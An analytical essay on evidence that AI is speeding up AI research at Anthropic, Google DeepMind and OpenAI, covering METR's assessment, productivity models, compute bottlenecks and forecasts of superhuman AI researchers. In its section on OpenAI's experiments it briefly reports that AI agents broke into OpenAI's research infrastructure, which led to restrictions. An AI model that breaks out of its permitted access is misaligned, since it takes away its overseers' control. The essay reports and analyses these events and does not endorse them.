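METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, and they saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from getting faster still. METR measured the pace of progress first and then asked what had caused it, whereas Greenblatt and Kwa had started from staff productivity and worked towards the pace.

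### What METR saw and what it could publish

The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a list from METR that includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get the chance to.

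Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

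Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR on what caused it and on the absence of bottlenecks. Full publication might not have settled these questions, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what to make of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

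METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### How METR measured the pace

The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty. In the form that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses for a similar index of maths benchmarks, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

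p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time, and a model two units above it does so 88% of the time. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because the benchmarks they share are enough to put them on one scale. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, the company's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

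METR found that the trend in scores was 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026) puts the later trend at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The assumption matters because the scale has no natural unit. If the hardest benchmarks are further apart in difficulty than their positions on the index indicate, recent models have improved more than their scores show.

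Adding other developers' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is.

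The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and fewer of them remain difficult for Anthropic's models. So the doubling may not extend to open-ended work such as deciding which experiment to run.

### A faster trend or a single jump

Mythos Preview scored far above the models before it. Mowshowitz thinks the released models' scores alone could fit a one-time gain, after which Anthropic continued at its old pace. METR also had scores for later unreleased models, and it dated each one from the day most employees could use it. A lasting change looks more likely when those models are included.

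dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards. This version also fits well, and its later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay suspects that the speedup was about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently, but acknowledges that the error bars are very big.

The two accounts lead to different forecasts. A company can't count on another jump like Mythos Preview every year, whereas a steeper slope means that whatever sped up progress is still speeding it up.

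### A bigger model can raise both capability and code

Anthropic's engineers were merging more code while the company's models were improving faster, but this doesn't show that the extra code produced the better models. A larger training run would also produce a more capable model, which the staff would then use to write more code. The amount of code and the pace of improvement would rise together even if none of the new code improved any model.

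Mythos Preview shows why this is a practical problem. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* names a larger training run as another likely factor. Once employees had the model, it helped them write more code, but any research it sped up could only improve later models. Code output and capability over those months would be closely correlated, mostly because the model increased code output.

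METR had Anthropic's data on training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the speedup. Compute has kept growing, but growth at the old rate should produce progress at roughly the old rate. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation other than AI assistance. It is weaker evidence against a single jump, because total training compute can stay on its long-run trend while one model gets an unusually large share.

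Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one called it probably the biggest factor. But Anthropic was already growing quickly before October 2025, so hiring, too, can explain the speedup only if the company started adding researchers faster or hiring better ones.

A cleaner test would compare models trained with the same amount of compute. If each new generation gets more out of that compute than the old trend predicts, research has sped up, whatever the size of the largest training run. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress that bear on this, but Anthropic redacted them. Such estimates can also be poor. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It adds that much of the measured progress may come from better data.

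### New training methods have sped up progress before

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024. Epoch AI tested whether progress changed at that point by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, the ECI, METR's time horizons and the maths index. Two straight lines fitted these three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

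Epoch AI found no speedup on the fourth measure, WeirdML. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on that kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

Agents wrote very little of Anthropic's code in 2024, so a speedup as large as the one METR found can happen without much help from AI. Epoch AI doesn't credit reasoning alone, because within the same few months companies made other changes to how they build and use models, including more reinforcement learning and more compute to run each model.

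METR's choice of dates reduces the risk of confusing the two speedups. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after that change, and the doubling at Anthropic comes on top of the industry's faster trend. The dates would not prevent the confusion if Anthropic benefited from the new methods later than its competitors did, or if it found another powerful method in late 2025.

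METR does think that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Its figure of about 80% applies only to the speedup still under way in October 2026, and it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI, and one researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the description "non-AI factor". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI are also missing from the public version. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full report.)

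A shift from one cause to the other is plausible, because a new training method brings a burst of easy improvements that companies gradually use up, while help from AI grows with each model. But readers can't check the 80% figure, and the benchmark trend would look the same if the right figure were 40%.

### People still direct the research

METR mainly describes AI helping people do research. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. People still come up with the ideas, and AI makes them faster to test. METR judged that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

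This agrees with Anthropic's own measurements from August, in which Claude led about a quarter of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. The public report gives no separate figures for the stages of model training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the speedup came from faster implementation and how much from AI helping people choose experiments or interpret results. If that help contributed a lot, the doubling is weaker evidence of what automated coding can do alone.

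### How much more productive the staff would have to be

Cotra converts the doubling into a labour gain in the same two steps as Greenblatt. To produce that doubling, software progress has to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times after including the uncertainty about AI's role. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weights, so the labour gain must be the square of this 2-to-3-fold speedup, or 4 to 9 times.

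The table applies the same reasoning to METR's whole range, assuming that AI caused 80% of the speedup, measured on a logarithmic scale, and, following Greenblatt, that software accounts for two thirds of progress.

| Overall progress | Part due to AI | Software progress due to AI | Labour gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.35× | 1.8× |
| 2× | 1.7× | 2.1× | 4.5× |
| 3× | 2.4× | 3.1× | 9.7× |

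*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also puts the part due to AI at 1.7 and calculates that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The labour gain is close to Greenblatt's April estimate of 1.55 at the low end of METR's range and well above Kwa's July estimate of 2.5 at the middle. Some increase is expected because Anthropic had better models by October, but the range is too wide to show which earlier estimate was more accurate.

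Cotra thinks the present gain may have to be about tenfold, because improvements get harder to find. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls have the same weaknesses as the March survey, so they add little support for Cotra's rough calculation.

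The middle estimate would matter for Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July, the threshold is twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed it. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company said the true figure was plausibly higher. After reading the private version, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

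### Does the doubling rule out a compute bottleneck?

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asked what the assessment implies for a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. He divided the loop into three stages: more capable models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He thought the first stage now looked much stronger, the second somewhat stronger, and the third a little stronger.

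METR has since tested the first stage more directly. In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. The comparison avoids the problem of the larger training run because the task and the working time stay the same. But the pilot covers one well-defined engineering task, and participants did not choose the goal. METR's other November results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concern what public models can do.

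The second stage is evidence about whether compute limits research. Davidson argues that extra labour has already made progress about twice as fast while compute kept growing at its old rate. Strong bottleneck views hold that progress can go no faster than the scarcer input allows, so the extra labour should have made little difference. He concludes that the evidence rules out such views, but that compute could still become a limit later.

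Any speedup from labour requires an elasticity of substitution, σ, above 0, and a larger speedup raises the minimum. With equal weights on labour and compute in the CES formula, the 2.1-fold gain in software progress from the table requires a σ above 0.52. The gain at the bottom of METR's range requires a σ above 0.30, and the gain at the top requires one above 0.62. The middle estimate therefore only just excludes the value of 0.5 that Jones uses for research tasks, and the low estimate easily allows it.

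The inference also holds only if the labour caused the faster progress. If a new training method made improvements easier to find, progress could double with no extra research effort. Davidson recognises this, and says that anyone who doubts AI's role should conclude instead that research effort yields more progress than expected. That would strengthen the third stage of the loop but provide no evidence about compute bottlenecks.

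Davidson's argument also assumes that compute for experiments didn't grow faster than before. METR's confident statement is about training compute, and METR did not verify how Anthropic divides its computing power, so the company could have kept training on its old trend while moving chips from other work into experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights, twice the expected experiment compute would by itself make software progress 1.4 times as fast. Agents may also have saved compute by finding bugs early and stopping useless runs, as Kokotajlo and Lifland predicted in *AI 2027*. AI would then have caused the speedup, but the company couldn't repeat the gain once it had eliminated the waste.

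Davidson's caution about later limits is well justified. For each σ, the next table shows the labour gain needed to make software progress 2.1 times as fast, and the fastest it could go with unlimited labour and no extra chips.

| σ | Labour gain needed for 2.1× | Ceiling on software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Not possible | 2× |
| 0.6 | 10× | 2.8× |
| 0.7 | 6.4× | 5× |
| 0.87 | 4.9× | 103× |
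| 1 | 4.5× | None |

The same doubling is compatible with a limit just ahead or with no limit. The more staff productivity has already risen to produce that doubling, the closer the limit appears. If Anthropic's researchers are 12 times as productive and software progress is only 2.1 times as fast, σ is about 0.58 and progress can reach at most 2.6 times its earlier rate. If a 4.5-fold productivity gain was enough to double progress, compute is hardly a bottleneck yet. Cotra's explanation for a large labour gain, that improvements have become harder to find, would produce the same numbers without any shortage of chips. A better measurement of the labour gain would therefore help, but only together with Anthropic's figures on algorithmic progress.

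METR saw no bottleneck, and that finding deserves some weight because its team knew more than any outsider. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the finding as covering the next year, which is too short to rule out a limit that appears only after much larger gains in labour. Davidson also still thinks many improvements in algorithms may depend on ever larger training runs. Anthropic's training runs kept growing throughout the period METR studied, so we can't tell from the doubling how fast research would go if the runs stopped growing.

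## What Google DeepMind and OpenAI measured

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Google DeepMind looked for a speedup in its own progress and found none that it considered significant. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives as its first finding about automated research that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". End-to-end refers to the whole process that leads to a better model, not just single steps such as coding. The second finding is that AI is taking over some components of research while humans remain involved.

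### A steady index

Google tracks its models with an internal capability index, which combines results on many tests into one score. The index rose at a steady rate. If AI were speeding up research a lot, new models should score further and further above the old trend. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

Google's explanation is plausible, since its parent company Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. Still, Argon is one model, and it got the extra chips, extra effort and better agents at about the same time.

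To estimate how large a speedup Google could have missed, suppose its index normally rises 15 points a year, about the earlier rate on Anthropic's index, and individual models typically land within two points of the trend. The table shows how many extra points a speedup would have added.

| Speed of overall progress | Extra points after 5 months | Extra points after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 0.6 | 1.5 |
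| 1.3× | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 2× | 6.3 | 15 |

On these assumptions, a twofold speedup that began in the spring would have been hard to overlook by September, but a 1.3-fold speedup would have added only two points, which is no more than the usual scatter. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers have to become about twice as productive to make overall progress 1.3 times as fast, so agents could have made Google's staff much more productive without visibly changing the trend.

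In a July note, METR (2026) describes capability trends as a lagging measure, because a research gain shows up only once a finished model includes it. We can therefore learn little from Google's October evidence about the effect of its newest agents. Google's result may also depend on how its index is scaled, as METR's result at Anthropic did.

### Most of the code, but few whole changes

Google's coding figures look much more dramatic than its index. AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

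But agents produced only about 12% of code changes alone, up from 7.5% in April. A person steered or contributed to the rest. The share of changes written mostly by AI doubled over the same five months.

Those percentages don't measure how much of a person's time each change takes, which determines how much faster coding goes. Suppose a typical change used to take four hours by hand. If a person now spends one hour steering each of the 88%, and none on the rest, the average change takes 0.88 hours of their time and coding goes about 4.5 times as fast. If steering takes three hours, coding goes only 1.5 times as fast. The changes that agents make alone contribute little, since the speedups without them would be 4 and 1.3.

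If coding used to take half of researchers' time, these speedups raise labour output to 2.1 or 1.2 times the old level under the Cobb-Douglas formula. Greenblatt's conversion then makes overall progress 1.3 or 1.1 times as fast as before. Google's coding figures are therefore easy to reconcile with its steady index, even if agents save people a lot of typing.

The example treats all changes as equally large, which they surely aren't. Agents probably work alone mostly on small and routine changes. A company may also let agents work with less supervision on rough code for a quick experiment than on production code.

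### Kavukcuoglu's statement in November

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The News International defines the term as AI helping scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors. It links his statement to a faster launch schedule, in which Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

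This sounds like a reversal of the October report. The six weeks in between are a short time in AI development, and the models released by mid-November must have been well under way when Google wrote its report, so a change during that period may not explain the difference. The research behind those models could have sped up over the summer without affecting the index yet. A burst of releases is weak evidence of that, though, because a company can release several versions of a model without speeding up the underlying research.

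I think the two statements differ mostly in what they compare. Google's report compares recent progress with past progress. Kavukcuoglu was talking about what contributed to recent progress, and AI can contribute a lot to progress that is no faster than before. Suppose improvements have become harder to find, so that without AI the lab would now progress at 0.8 times its old pace. If AI makes research 1.25 times as fast, the lab is back at its old pace. The index rises steadily, and AI is still responsible for a fifth of the progress.

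A steady index therefore doesn't imply an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1. But Google has also been adding chips and investment, and if progress stayed level even though both grew faster, AI's contribution would have to be smaller.

Kavukcuoglu's description of recursive self-improvement is also broad enough to include AI help with debugging a training run, even if a person chose everything about the run. A company also has reason to be cautious about declaring dangerous acceleration in a safety report and to sound impressive in an interview. The report and the remark can both be true, because neither includes an estimate of how fast Google would progress without AI.

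### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more detail about how its researchers use agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that as of mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked.

OpenAI gets this number by adding up how long its coding agents run and dividing by eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. The total can be this high because many agents run at once, including subagents, which other agents start. The human side of the ratio covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

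By October the average had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Spending grew faster. At OpenAI's public prices, the value of the median researcher's daily use rose from over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same pace. Part of the increase in spending came from researchers switching to more expensive models.

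An hour of agent time is a poor unit of labour because its value varies. An agent that writes a day's worth of code in ten minutes adds only ten minutes to the total, while four agents that each spend an hour failing to fix the same bug add four hours. If OpenAI switched to a model that did the same work in half the time, measured agent labour would halve even though the output was unchanged. So 3.1 agent-workdays could be worth more or less than 3.1 days of human work, and we can't tell which from the ratio alone.

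OpenAI warns that, because of bottlenecks, the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with its activity figures. A second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), lists agent use under "inputs" and experiments, lines of code and the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index under "outputs".

### What researchers would give up for their agents

The November report also contains a survey that comes closer to measuring the value of the agents' work. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount or, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), 30% of its computing power.

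If a team of ten would give up four people in exchange for agents, six people with agents are worth about ten without, which is a parallel labour acceleration of 1.67. At October's average, those six would run about 34 agent-workdays a day to replace four human workdays, or between eight and nine agent-workdays for each human one.

Greenblatt's formula can also convert the answers into speedups. If doubling staff speed is worth as much as quadrupling headcount, as the AI Futures Model assumes, a 1.67-fold gain in headcount makes software progress 1.15 times as fast. Under the same formula, 30% less computing power would cancel out a 1.17-fold speedup. The two answers are surprisingly close, and both make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

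That estimate is far below the doubling METR found at Anthropic, and it may be too low. Respondents may have hesitated to say they would swap close colleagues for software. If they imagined falling back on older agents instead of none, their answers leave out what the older agents provide. The estimate could also be too high, because a manager with ten people may be able to spare the four least productive more easily than an average four. The survey is still more useful than the runtime figure, because respondents had to weigh agents against colleagues, who also produce research.

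### How much steering the agents need

OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish a researcher's task without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the improvement could come from people learning which tasks to hand over. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing code that runs finished models for users.

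Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such records with forecasts based on benchmarks. An extrapolation from METR's benchmark implies that the best AI in early September should have completed 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam's central estimate of that task length is about 12 minutes from OpenAI's records, which is 133 times shorter, and about 9 minutes from Google's. If agents can be trusted with only a few minutes of real work, it makes sense that people at Google still take part in 88% of code changes.

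The required reliability matters a great deal because OpenAI's success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. A logistic curve through the two October figures gives a task length of about 15 minutes at 80% reliability but more than two hours at 50%. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of them are, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A researcher who can quickly see whether an agent has failed may accept a 50% success rate, while one who has to check every line may save little time even at 80%.

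### More experiments, with people choosing them

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. This is a closer measure of research output, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a lot over the period. More chips would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

August was also an unusual month in which to set a record. In July, OpenAI had restricted its training systems after agents broke into its research infrastructure, and on 7 August it added restrictions on its new model, Astra, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. Total chip use hardly changed,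 though researchers had lost much of their access to the model they presumably most wanted to work on. A count of experiments or chip-hours would barely change either, even if the replacement experiments were much less valuable.

The agents' work remains mostly implementation. OpenAI used a classification by Epoch AI to sort the text its agents produced into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the text. The technical help seems to be useful, since several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them.

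For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's interviewees said people had come up with the ideas the company sampled, and they complained about the agents' research judgement. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining.

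## How long humans may go on choosing the directions

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people still choose most research directions, though agents have begun to contribute ideas. The value of automated coding depends on both how long this continues and how fast research goes in the meantime. Suppose AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic in late 2026. The company would gain less than three months of extra progress over four months, and more than two years over three years.

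The speedup also shortens the stage in which humans choose the directions, because faster progress means AI learns to choose them sooner. If that would take one more year at the old pace, a 1.7-fold speedup cuts it to seven months, and if it would take six more years, to three and a half. Forecasting the length of this stage therefore requires estimating how much more progress AI needs before it can choose directions, and forecasters disagree widely about this.

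### How the forecasts moved during 2026

In the April Redwood Research post about Anthropic's survey, Greenblatt tentatively estimated that the automated coder was four years away and that "AI R&D parity", meaning AI that matches human researchers, was five years away. If serial labour acceleration had truly been fourfold, the coder would have been about 1.3 years away and parity about 2.5.

So the news would have brought the coder 2.7 years closer but left roughly a year between the coder and parity. Greenblatt clearly didn't expect research skill to arrive within weeks of coding skill, although the difference between two medians isn't quite a forecast of the time between the milestones. *AI 2027* had allowed four months between its two milestones.

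The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts more often. In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff, was mid-2028. That date was partly based on his impression of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the project, the model seemed so capable that he cut the length of task an automated coder must complete 80% of the time from three years of human work to one.

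*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, saw an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029.

Less than three months later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and the group moved its forecasts much further. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues write that they all now think the SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo therefore expects the SAR earlier than the date he gave in April for the coder. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

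Others accept much of the same evidence but expect a longer wait. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) builds a variant of the AI Futures Project's model in which one kind of research judgement improves slowly. The variant predicts that TED-AI will arrive in February 2029.

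| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, April | Automated coder | About 2030 |
| Greenblatt, April | AI R&D parity | About 2031 |
| Greenblatt, April, if the fourfold gain were real | AI R&D parity | Late 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, August | SAR | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | SAR | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
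| ronbodkin, November | TED-AI | February 2029 |

Greenblatt's conditional forecast implies a later date than the November one. By Greenblatt's formula, if AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold by October, staff were about 3.7 times as productive, close to the fourfold gain in the conditional forecast. If parity comes 2.5 years after a gain of that size, it will come in spring 2029, well over a year later than the AI Futures Project now expects the SAR. Greenblatt may have changed his mind since April, but the comparison shows that people can agree on the present speedup and still disagree about how soon AI will take over choosing directions.

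### What counts as a superhuman researcher

The November update describes the SAR roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. If this test is taken literally, AI could pass it without matching the best people's research taste, because the human team would have to write all its code by hand.

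In the AI Futures Model, automated coding makes research about 2.9 times as fast, and a top researcher's taste is 3.7 times the median. The AI-only company would therefore match the team of top researchers if its taste were 3.7 / 2.9, or about 1.3, times the median, which is only about the 72nd percentile of human researchers.

A company that had such an AI would still want its best people to choose the experiments. The model's formal definition avoids this problem by requiring the AI to match the best researcher's taste. A forecast of when the SAR will arrive must therefore use this stricter definition if it is also to be a forecast of when humans will stop choosing the directions.

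Even then, the company might keep people in charge. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until an AI system has the necessary abilities from the time until AI has taken over AI research, with humans functionally out of the loop. ronbodkin also considers a requirement that humans understand and answer for the research, which would give researchers extra work.

### What the November forecast rests on

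Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast the SAR.

| Method | Forecast for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
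| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

They also cite a simple model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if software progress can sustain its own acceleration. That would put the SAR in 2027.

These methods agree quite well, but they share much of their evidence. METR's assessment influenced the group most. Several of the methods use Anthropic's index or its employees' reports, and none starts from a direct measurement of how well AI chooses research directions.

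It is hard to predict from Anthropic's automation figures how long humans will go on choosing the directions. By August, Claude led about a quarter of the work, but always from a person's instruction, and it did none of the work fully autonomously. Claude probably took over the easier tasks first, so the trend may slow as it reaches the choice of what to study.

Lifland and colleagues got the February 2027 forecast by taking simulations with different parameter values and keeping those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In the median simulation they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. The date gets later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May, because those that match both speedups tend to have slower growth.

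Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. Someone who took that 4% at face value would need evidence at least 24 times as likely under a large speedup as under a smaller one to reach even odds. METR's evidence may not be that strong, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 for the whole speedup. One could also reasonably conclude, as the model's authors did, that the model was wrong. Their search for the reason was "highly preliminary" and led to no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that these would change the main result.

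Mowshowitz attributes much of the sudden change to people finally accepting what the companies had been saying for months. This may explain why forecasters changed their minds, but it adds no evidence about research taste.

### Anthropic's test of the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher led the session astray for a while. Various Claude models saw the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

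Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and that Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

The choice of moments strongly favours the models. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose a good next step 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model would still choose well at 80% of the moments when the researcher chose badly, so it would win about 80% of the comparisons with no better judgement than the researcher's. Real detours probably happen at moments that are difficult for everyone, and not every detour was a terrible choice, so a model with equal judgement should win less often than that. But a score of 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview's judgement was as good as a researcher's. A second researcher, shown the same moments, might have scored just as well.

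The model had another advantage because the judge could see what went wrong with the researcher's step, but nobody had carried out the model's suggestion. The judge could therefore prefer that suggestion even if it would have wasted just as much time.

Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison with people, and uses the human choice as a yardstick for comparing models. The data suit that purpose better because all the models faced the same 129 moments. With that sample size, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the 13-point rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

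The test also concerns fairly small decisions. Working out what to check after a crash is closer to debugging than to choosing what a team should study for the next six months. Anthropic argues that everyday research is largely a chain of such small decisions, and that an agent good at making them could eventually run a whole investigation.

In another study, Anthropic's agents made larger choices, designing every experiment themselves. They had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

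However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The agents were very good at choosing experiments when they had a clear score to raise. A human researcher would also have to ask whether raising that score was likely to help with the models the company uses.

### METR's tasks that are hard to score

METR's update of 20 November compares checkable work with work that needs more judgement. Kinniment and colleagues found that, on mostly software tasks with checkable answers, the length of task that AI can complete half the time has been doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's new, harder tasks, that length is now up to 27 hours for public models. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

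The models did much worse at designing new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing an evaluation is more like choosing research directions than coding is. The designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring and foresee how a model might score well without having it. A program can't check the design in a few seconds, and even an expert may find a flaw only after running the evaluation.

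Models are getting better at designing evaluations, though. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A model can be above the bar without producing a useful design, as happened here, if the bar is for acceptable work and a useful evaluation has to be better than that.

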